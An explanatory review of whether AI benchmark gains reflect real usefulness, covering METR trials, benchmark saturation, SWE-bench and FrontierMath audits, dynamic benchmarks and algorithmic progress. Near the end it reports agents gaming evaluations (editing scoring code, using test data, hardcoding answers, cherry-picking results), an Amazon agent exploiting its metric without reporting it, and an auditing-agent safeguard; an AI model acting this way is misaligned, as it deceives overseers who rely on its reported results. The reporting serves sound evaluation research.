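METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

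The study's evidence about gains is less certain. The rate at which maintainers accepted the models' work rose more slowly than the test scores. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When only models that held the record at release were included, it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. SWE-bench scores clearly exaggerated how much of the models' work was ready to use, but it is unclear whether they also exaggerated the rate of improvement. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

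### Randomised trials with software developers

METR also measured whether AI saves developers time. The blog essay *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in METR's first trial, from February to June 2025. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them faster. At the time, leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

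METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI helped most, which probably made its estimates too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their hours hard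 to count.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models speed developers up materially. The trial alone doesn't establish that. The best support comes from combining its estimates with the direction of their bias, which still leaves the size of the gain unknown.

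### From lines of code to released software

Faster coding doesn't guarantee more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, because current developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

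The table gives activity after adopting all the types of tool studied, as a multiple of what the researchers would expect without them.

| Stage of work | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes the most autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) that the researchers didn't calculate those agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with releases and still far more than 30%.

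Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the work that people still have to do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code X and human effort H had equal weight in producing finished work Y, this elasticity would give

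Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from X = 1 and H = 1, doubling the code raises finished work by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort has not changed. The real weights may differ, but when the two inputs are this hard to substitute for each other, improving only one of them can raise finished work by only a limited amount.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from 2025 onward, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data can't show which.

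This was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to become busier. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no sign that adopters were already becoming more active than the others. The steep fall from code to releases is more convincing than any single figure in the table, since an unusually busy period should raise releases too. But commit and release counts don't measure quality, and the data leave out most software that companies write for themselves.

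### Medical advice through a conversation

People who feel ill may not know which symptoms to mention to a model, whereas software developers usually know what they want from one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or any source they would normally use at home. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios and had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance.

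The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each step.

| Step | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions it to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names it in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

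The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants who used their normal sources as for those who used the language models. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, but participants who used them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the group without them.

The first loss occurred when participants described their symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left necessary information out of their opening message, and they added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants' choices were hardly more accurate than if they had accepted every suggestion.

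Medical exam questions did not reveal this problem. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model, the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

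The study dates from autumn 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher medical benchmark scores will lead to better results for users, and finding out would require repeating the experiment with current models. The participants were also acting out a scenario and did not have the symptoms themselves.

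### Which losses better models could remove

These studies found losses both in what reaches the model and in what people do with its output. Some of these losses involve abilities that benchmarks could test, such as asking a patient the right question or following a project's coding standards. Once developers have a score for such an ability, they can work to raise it, but the simulated patients show how easily the test could leave out what makes the task hard.

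Other losses come from limits outside the model. A maintainer has limited time to review patches, and better patches take less work to review but still take some, so a real improvement in the model can lead to a much smaller increase in finished work.

The evidence that benchmark gains carried over is stronger than the low absolute results suggest. Tools that complete lines of code increased releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer increased them by a further 20%. METR's estimates for returning developers also moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year. Benchmark scores rose alongside these improvements, but the tools around the models changed too, and nobody varied benchmark ability alone. Bean's study can't show a gain because it covered only one generation of models.

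### Benchmark competition or computing power

Over the same years, laboratories greatly increased the computing power they used for training. Researchers may have found the methods behind the new abilities by trying to raise benchmark scores, or the added computing power may have produced most of the improvement that the benchmarks measured.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson credits benchmarks such as ImageNet with starting the deep learning revolution. He argues that deep networks carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a test everyone understood to change people's minds. He thinks acceptance could otherwise have taken many more years. GLUE may have helped spread pretraining in a similar way, because researchers could show the advantage of BERT and its successors on tasks that other groups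 already used.

The history also fits the view that hardware drove progress. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), researchers had discussed deep networks for decades but widely considered them computationally impractical, a problem that graphics processors later solved. AlexNet ran on these processors and won on ImageNet, so the events of 2012 can't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the benchmark. The transformer also suits this hardware, because it processes all the words of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to read them in order.

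The best numerical evidence for the role of computing power comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's score depends on its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the rest to the individual model.

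Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Using ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69% accuracy. The best late model used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best early one, which adds about 2.9 to the log-odds. Improvements in method shared across the field had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, adding about 0.7.

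Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. Part of this gain may come from training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied, because the regression would count its effect as greater efficiency.

The analysis can't show who deserves credit for transformers and pretraining, because its data begin in 2022, when nearly every developer already used both. It measures how much extra compute helps once a field has methods that can use it. It also calculates compute as model size times the amount of training text, so it can't separate the effect of processing power from that of data. The analysis covers mainly one benchmark, though a second analysis using difficult maths problems gave broadly similar results.

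*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises an argument by Koch and Peterson that connects the two explanations. They argue that competition for higher scores favoured deep learning, because its scores rise reliably with scale, and that this helped to push out other approaches from about 2014. On this account, most of the gains came from compute, but benchmarks led researchers to the methods that could make use of it. This fits both Wilson's recollection and the regression, but it doesn't prove that researchers would have chosen different methods without benchmarks.

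Comparing language research before and after it adopted benchmarks doesn't settle whether benchmark gains became useful abilities, because the field was also changing in other ways. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers recalled that their community had once judged small demonstrations by eye. Benchmarks became prominent in the late 1990s and early 2000s, while statistical methods were replacing hand-written rules and the field was growing quickly.

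An experiment could partly separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute and data. Researchers could train pre-2017 language model designs on modern data with modern amounts of compute, tune them as carefully as transformers, and compare the results on practical tasks. If the older designs came close, compute and data would explain most of the improvement. If they fell far behind, the choice of method would matter more, but the experiment wouldn't show whether researchers needed public benchmarks to make that choice.

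## How the field replaces worn-out benchmarks

Benchmark climbing works only while the benchmark separates better methods from worse ones. When it stops doing so, people have to notice, find out what went wrong, and repair the test or build another, as they did when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. This outer loop is slower than the climbing itself, usually taking months or years. Scores are a poor guide to it because they don't show whether the test is still worth passing.

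Saturation is the easiest sign of wear to see, since the top scores bunch together on the leaderboard. But scores can also bunch together well below 100%, because the systems may share a weakness or the answer key may contain errors that would lose even a perfect system points. Finding out which requires checking the individual items.

### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If those scores are close together but far below the ceiling, the researchers call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

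Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test with n items:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models measured in units of noise. If the gap is small compared with the noise, S is close to 1. The researchers count a benchmark as saturated when S is at least 0.7. By this rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an S of 0.9 or higher.

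The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, the number of test items, but the index divides by √n so that a few enormous test sets don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88% on 10,000 items. With √n, the noise in the gap is 4.4 points and S is 0.82, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With n, the noise is only 0.44 points, less than a quarter of the gap, and a standard test would easily separate the two models. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √n to n, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

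The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Five models that all scored about 20% would get a high value too.

The researchers then checked which features went with low saturation.

| Suspected protection | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test items | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No clear difference |
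| Items not made from templates | 46 without templates, 14 with | No clear difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English only | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Selection of items by experts | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic sets | Less saturated than others of similar age |
| Larger test set | All 60 | Less saturated |

The paper concludes that private test sets don't prevent saturation, but four private benchmarks are too few to establish this. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would have happened by chance about 6% of the time. Privacy is also meant to prevent contamination, which is a different problem. A private test can saturate because models have mastered the task, which is a good outcome.

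A larger test set does help, but part of its measured benefit comes from how the index is calculated. In the example above, cutting the test from 10,000 items to 100 raises S from 0.82 to 0.98 even if every score stays the same. More items help people see small differences between models, but they don't make the task harder.

Age had a weaker effect than the paper's summary suggests. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that considered all the features together. The sample probably understates the effect of age, because a benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports since 2022, which would exclude old tests that developers had already abandoned.

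### Models that outscore ImageNet's labels

ImageNet's labels contain errors because of how its creators collected them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the creators searched the web for a class, such as "whippet", and then asked crowdworkers whether each picture contained a whippet. The workers never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were. If a search returned the wrong kind of dog, a worker who couldn't tell the breeds apart would probably accept it.

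The question also told workers to ignore other objects in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues had people examine 10,000 of the validation pictures and found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 2,156 of them. In 650 of these, most people thought the official answer was not the main object.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Six models proposed labels for each picture, and the official label always stayed on the list. The researchers kept the official label when all six models agreed with it. They showed each of the other 24,889 pictures to five raters, who saw up to eight possible labels side by side and could accept more than one. The final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and a model is right if its first choice is any of the accepted labels.

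The new labels make it possible to grade the official labels as if they were a model's predictions. The official labels scored 90.02%. Two models did slightly better, Noisy Student with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%, and a combination of three models reached 91.20%. When a recent model and the official label disagreed and only one was right by the new labels, the model was right more often.

BiT-L was one of the six models that proposed labels, which may have helped it, but Noisy Student did just as well without proposing any. The researchers also counted the official labels as a sixth vote on pictures of animals, which favoured those labels. So the result is probably not an artefact of the relabelling, though the margin is only half a point.

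A model can keep gaining on the official labels after this point by learning their quirks. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are ImageNet classes too. A system that recognised everything in these pictures and named one correct object at random would match the official label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, so it had learned which of several right answers ImageNet tended to use. This may explain why each point gained on the official labels came with only 0.51 points on the new labels for the stronger half of models, compared with 0.86 for the weaker half.

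The relabelling removed more than half of the mistakes, and the researchers expected the repaired benchmark to remain useful for years. But Tsipras and colleagues found that by then ordinary annotators could hardly tell a good model's answers from the official ones. The next round of checking would need people who know more than the model, such as experts on dog breeds.

### OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks

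Programming benchmarks already need experts to check them. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair an older benchmark, SWE-bench (2023). In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 that seemed fair.

By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company, which had helped create this version, looked for the reason. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

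- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a detail that the problem never mentioned. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had repaired three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to the 138 hard problems, but they are enough to explain the slowdown. If 59.4% of those problems are faulty, that is 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct patches but couldn't guess the unstated requirements would score at most about 84%, only three points above the record.

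A model could score above that level if it had already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the description didn't specify, and recalled which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their official solutions word for word. Above about 84%, a higher score could therefore reflect more contamination instead of better programming.

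OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete patch could pass, a problem METR's maintainers had also found in SWE-bench Verified. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. Broken tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the two effects don't cancel out predictably.

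OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so an audit by a non-competitor would be more credible. But readers can check the examples it names, and the company had little reason to invent faults in a test it had recommended. OpenAI attributes the problems to the source of the tasks. Project maintainers write tests to check one particular patch, often after long discussion, not to judge every other solution to the same problem.

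### FrontierMath's corrections and its hardest tier

Writing new problems avoids this difficulty, but the new problems can still contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked for Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the set.

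In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. Anyone who saw scores level off at that score would have concluded that the remaining problems were too hard for machines.

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from completion to a near-perfect score in about 14 months. It was completed on June 30, 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an early test in which GPT-5 Pro scored 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the company's new model, or about one missed problem. That score is from the corrected version of the tier, so part of the rise from 38% is due to the corrections.

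OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems, which may have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some evidence against this. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. The difference is not statistically significant, but leaked answers would have caused a difference in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra missed so few problems that it must have solved nearly all of the ones OpenAI had not seen.

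FrontierMath wore out for a better reason than SWE-bench Verified did. Its remaining problems appear to be sound, and the best model can solve them. Both benchmarks need replacing, but only FrontierMath produced a clear result.

### Benchmarks that collect current models' mistakes

A benchmark's organisers can keep adding items that current models get wrong, instead of replacing the whole benchmark every few years. *Dynabench* (2021) is a platform for this. People write items, see at once whether a model answers correctly, and submit those it gets wrong. The model's developers then train it on the new items, and the next round uses the improved model. Researchers had already built Adversarial NLI, a harder benchmark of the same kind as SNLI and MNLI, over several such rounds, hoping that a benchmark updated this way would never saturate.

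Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how far this can go. In their model, each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a model that gets at most a share ε of the current data wrong.
2. Annotators find the items from the real task that this model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these mistakes with the original data and all earlier batches of mistakes, in equal shares.

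At the end, all the models vote on each answer. The first three rounds help a great deal. Assume that the original data represent the real task well and that a perfect model exists. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of the task. Its mistakes make up half of the second round's data, so the second model can be wrong on at most 2ε of them. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the task. By the same reasoning, the third model shares at most 3ε² with the first and 6ε² with the second. A majority vote of three fails only when at least two are wrong, so its error is at most

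2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If each model is wrong on 1% of its data, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of the task.

Further rounds may not help, because each new batch reduces the older batches' share of the data. For the hundredth model, each batch makes up 1% of the data, so the model could get a whole old batch wrong and still meet the 1% standard. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data or the votes, there are cases where the error stays at ε²/8 or above.

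For ε = 1%, that lower limit is about 0.001%, nearly 90 times smaller than the 0.11% guaranteed after three rounds. So the proof rules out a guarantee of steady progress towards zero, but a fourth or tenth round could still be useful. Because the proof describes the worst case, the researchers also ran simulations to see what usually happens, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, using only items that a model was known to be able to learn. The error levelled off above zero on both. The simulations used small models and gave more weight to old items that a model had missed, rather than having annotators think of new ones.

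Progress lasted longer in an experiment with real annotators. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) collected 550 new sentences in each of 20 rounds, and stopped there because the model's results on validation data were beginning to level off. The model became harder to fool as the rounds went on. Each round also gave it more training data, which isn't part of the theory, so the two results don't contradict each other.

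Wrong labels do more damage here than on a fixed benchmark. Suppose that 5% of a two-class task has random labels and that a model is wrong on 1% of the rest. It will miss half of the random items, which is 2.5% of the task. If annotators collect its mistakes, more than 70% of the batch will have meaningless labels. Training on that batch will teach the model little, and the next batch will be similar. To guard against this, the 20-round experiment had other workers check every label and discarded items on which they disagreed. It discarded a slightly larger share of the items written to fool a model than of the others.

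Shirali and colleagues also found a design that reduces the error further, to the order of ε³. It runs three rounds, combines the models, and repeats this twice more on the combined models' mistakes. That takes nine rounds of annotation in a fixed sequence, which is a lot of organisation for a gain that depends on idealised assumptions.

### An agent that never questioned its metric

A research agent can run the fast loop, but it is unclear whether it would notice that its benchmark had stopped measuring the right thing. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) provides some evidence from Amazon, where Karpathy's loop ran for twelve weeks on two parts of a book recommendation system.

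One agent had to give each book a code with several levels. Books with the same first part of the code formed a broad group, and books that shared more of the code formed a narrower one. The agent's score, weighted coherence, measured how similar the books in each group were, with half the weight on the broadest level. The agent soon found that it could raise the score by allowing more codes. This split the books into ever smaller groups, many of which held a single book at the deeper levels, so nobody could have used the codes to browse.

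The researchers discovered this when they examined the results between runs. The agent hadn't reported it as a problem. They limited the agent's freedom to change the levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. The targets were now high coherence, groups that mostly held one genre, and a reasonable typical group size. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three at once or suggested that they might conflict. The researchers drew that conclusion themselves and designed a separate processing step to handle the conflict.

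The agent still did its assigned work very well, raising coherence from 0.348, the best that people had reached in two or three days of tuning, to 0.691. Coherence later rose to 0.735 after a person decided to feed the system different data about the books.

The other agent did something closer to questioning its task. Its score measured how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six recommendations. The system covered only the 17% of books with purchase records, and the score didn't account for the rest. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and added a way to place the other books by their descriptions, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this change, and it didn't improve the score. The instructions did include statistics that revealed the gap, and Chandran and colleagues think the agent would have missed it without them.

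The first agent's failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from one system at one company, and the agent's job was to raise the score, without changing the evaluation. The failure shows what such an agent does by default, but the same agent might have found the fault if someone had shown it the groups and asked whether a customer could use them. Locking the evaluation also protects against gaming, so an agent free to replace a bad metric would need some other check on its choice.

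### AI help with repairs

When people do use AI systems to look for faults in a benchmark, the systems find many. In the ImageNet relabelling, models proposed labels and human raters decided which were correct. The same researchers also used BiT-L to clean the training set without human review, discarding the roughly 10% of pictures whose labels didn't match its predictions. A standard ResNet-50 trained on the remaining pictures scored 0.4 points higher on the official labels and 0.3 points higher on the new ones. The gain is small, but raters had checked the new labels, so it doesn't just reflect agreement between models.

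The SWE-Bench Pro audit allows a more direct comparison between agents and people. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex then investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that were too lenient, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents and researcher.

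This suggests that the agents were cautious and missed tests that accept bad patches. These are harder to notice than tests that reject good patches, because they produce no failures to investigate. The engineers' figure isn't fully independent of the automated analysis, because they could consult it after forming a first opinion.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks it missed. Engineers could estimate that number by checking a random sample of those tasks. In FrontierMath's review, too, AI systems flagged errors and people confirmed them. Both repairs started because people decided that the benchmark needed checking.

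## Whether the improvements speed up later research

A research loop can slow down even when its benchmark is sound, because the easiest improvements tend to come first and later ones take more work to find. The loop speeds up only if its discoveries help later research more than this growing difficulty slows it.

Benchmark climbing could help later research by producing more efficient training methods, which let researchers run more experiments with the same amount of compute. It could also produce better AI systems, and if these systems do part of the research, they may find improvements that earlier systems missed.

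### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computing power two methods need to reach the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data from hundreds of published models to estimate that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that figure, an experiment that needed $22,000 worth of computing time with 2012 methods would need $1 worth with 2023 methods. The estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change such estimates nearly tenfold.

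Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the gain. They trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way a model keeps track of word order. Most single changes saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for other advances, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76 times.

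That left a nearly 300-fold gap. The researchers suspected that some inventions help more in larger training runs. As compute C increases, the avoidable part of a model's error often falls in proportion to a power of C. If it falls as C^(−b) with the old method and as C^(−a) with the new one, where a is larger than b, the efficiency gain grows in proportion to

C^(1 − b/a)

If b/a were 0.8, for example, the gain would quadruple with every 1,000-fold increase in compute.

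Gundlach's team found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of prediction quality, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The table shows the team's extrapolation of these curves to a large training run of 2023. The shares in the last column use logarithms because efficiency gains multiply.

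| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. The remaining 6.5-fold gap could reflect data selection, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

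The extrapolation is long, since a large run in 2023 used more than a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fitted curves. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs. Unequal tuning had misled researchers about LSTMs before, until Melis and colleagues retested them in 2017. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also considered changes in how error falls with scale and judged their effect negligible, although it inferred this from published results rather than from controlled experiments. Gundlach and colleagues report that two changes, the transformer and the better balance, keep a majority share even if the measured difference between the exponents is off by 25% in either direction.

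If they are right, much of the apparently steady progress came from using one invention at ever larger scale. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, which would have increased the transformer's advantage over LSTMs even if nobody had discovered anything new. Whether there is any measured progress can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a network for each word. The annual efficiency gain is 63% when these models are compared with LSTMs but zero when they are compared with ordinary transformers, because every model in the series is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

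This weakens the argument that cheaper experiments let research compound. Researchers try most new ideas on small models, where the total gain was under 100-fold. The much larger gain applies to final training runs at companies that can afford them.

### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. They took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At their largest compute budget, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

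Multiplying the two would give a 44-fold gain, but the combined improvement was 57% a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. As in Gundlach's experiments, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains would suggest.

Because the study used small models, it may exaggerate the importance of data. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Much research on model design also aims to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs. Patel and Han consider this a more important contribution than saving compute.

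Most of the data improvements came from filtering the same web pages more carefully, which can improve the data only so much. A contest that holds the training data constant can't reward better filtering. But research agents may be well suited to this work. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying alternatives and measuring the results.

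### Gaming and safeguards in AGENT4SCI

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, tested whether agents can make progress on problems scientists are working on. Their testbed, AGENT4SCI, gives an agent a scientific benchmark, the paper behind it, its code and the best published model. The agent's task is to improve the score.

In a pilot study, the researchers handed over the materials as the original authors had released them. Severe evaluation gaming occurred in 5 of 12 tasks:

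- Some agents reported results only for a favourable part of the test set.
- Some used information from the test set to choose models or settings.
- Some invented their own metric, or changed the scoring program to favour their model.
- Some wrote final answers directly into their programs or copied predictions from earlier runs.

The materials had made this easy. Scientific projects often lack fixed data splits, a clear definition of the metric or a complete scoring script. Zhong's team therefore rebuilt every task before the main study. They reproduced each published result, repaired the data splits and had two reviewers check the outcome. Each run then had three stages:

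1. The research agent works with the training and validation data and submits its code and trained models. It can't read the test set.
2. A separate agent runs the submitted models on the test set.
3. An auditing agent reads the record of the run and looks for misconduct.

Like AIRA2, this takes scoring away from the agent that does the research. The auditors flagged no run in the main study. Claude Opus was the default auditor, so the researchers had agents from three companies re-examine half of the runs, and those agents agreed. The auditors also caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. This is good evidence that they can recognise the kinds of gaming the researchers had already seen, but it doesn't rule out other kinds that both people and auditors missed.

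### Gains on 20 scientific benchmarks

AGENT4SCI contains 20 benchmarks from 11 scientific fields, with tasks such as finding dead trees in aerial photographs and identifying molecules from their mass spectra. Each agent had eight powerful graphics processors and 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the best published results by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4%.

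On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published result, but no single agent is shown to have done so on all of them. Opus did worse than the published model on two benchmarks. The smallest gains, between 1% and 2%, may be partly luck, because each comes from the best of four test scores.

Two benchmarks account for more than half of Opus's average gain, and the median gain was 5.6%. The size of a percentage gain also depends on the metric. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a relative gain of under 6% when measured by accuracy, but a 50% gain when measured by error, because the error is halved. The largest gain was a 64% cut in an error measure on PFDelta, a benchmark about electricity grids.

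Opus achieved that cut by adding a form of the error measure to the training objective and adjusting some settings. On pictures of Mars, it nearly doubled the score for detecting cones by replacing one standard detection network with another. The agents mostly made changes like these, such as tuning learning rates, enlarging networks or swapping in better components, and they rarely used knowledge of the science. Opus repeatedly described a common learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough.

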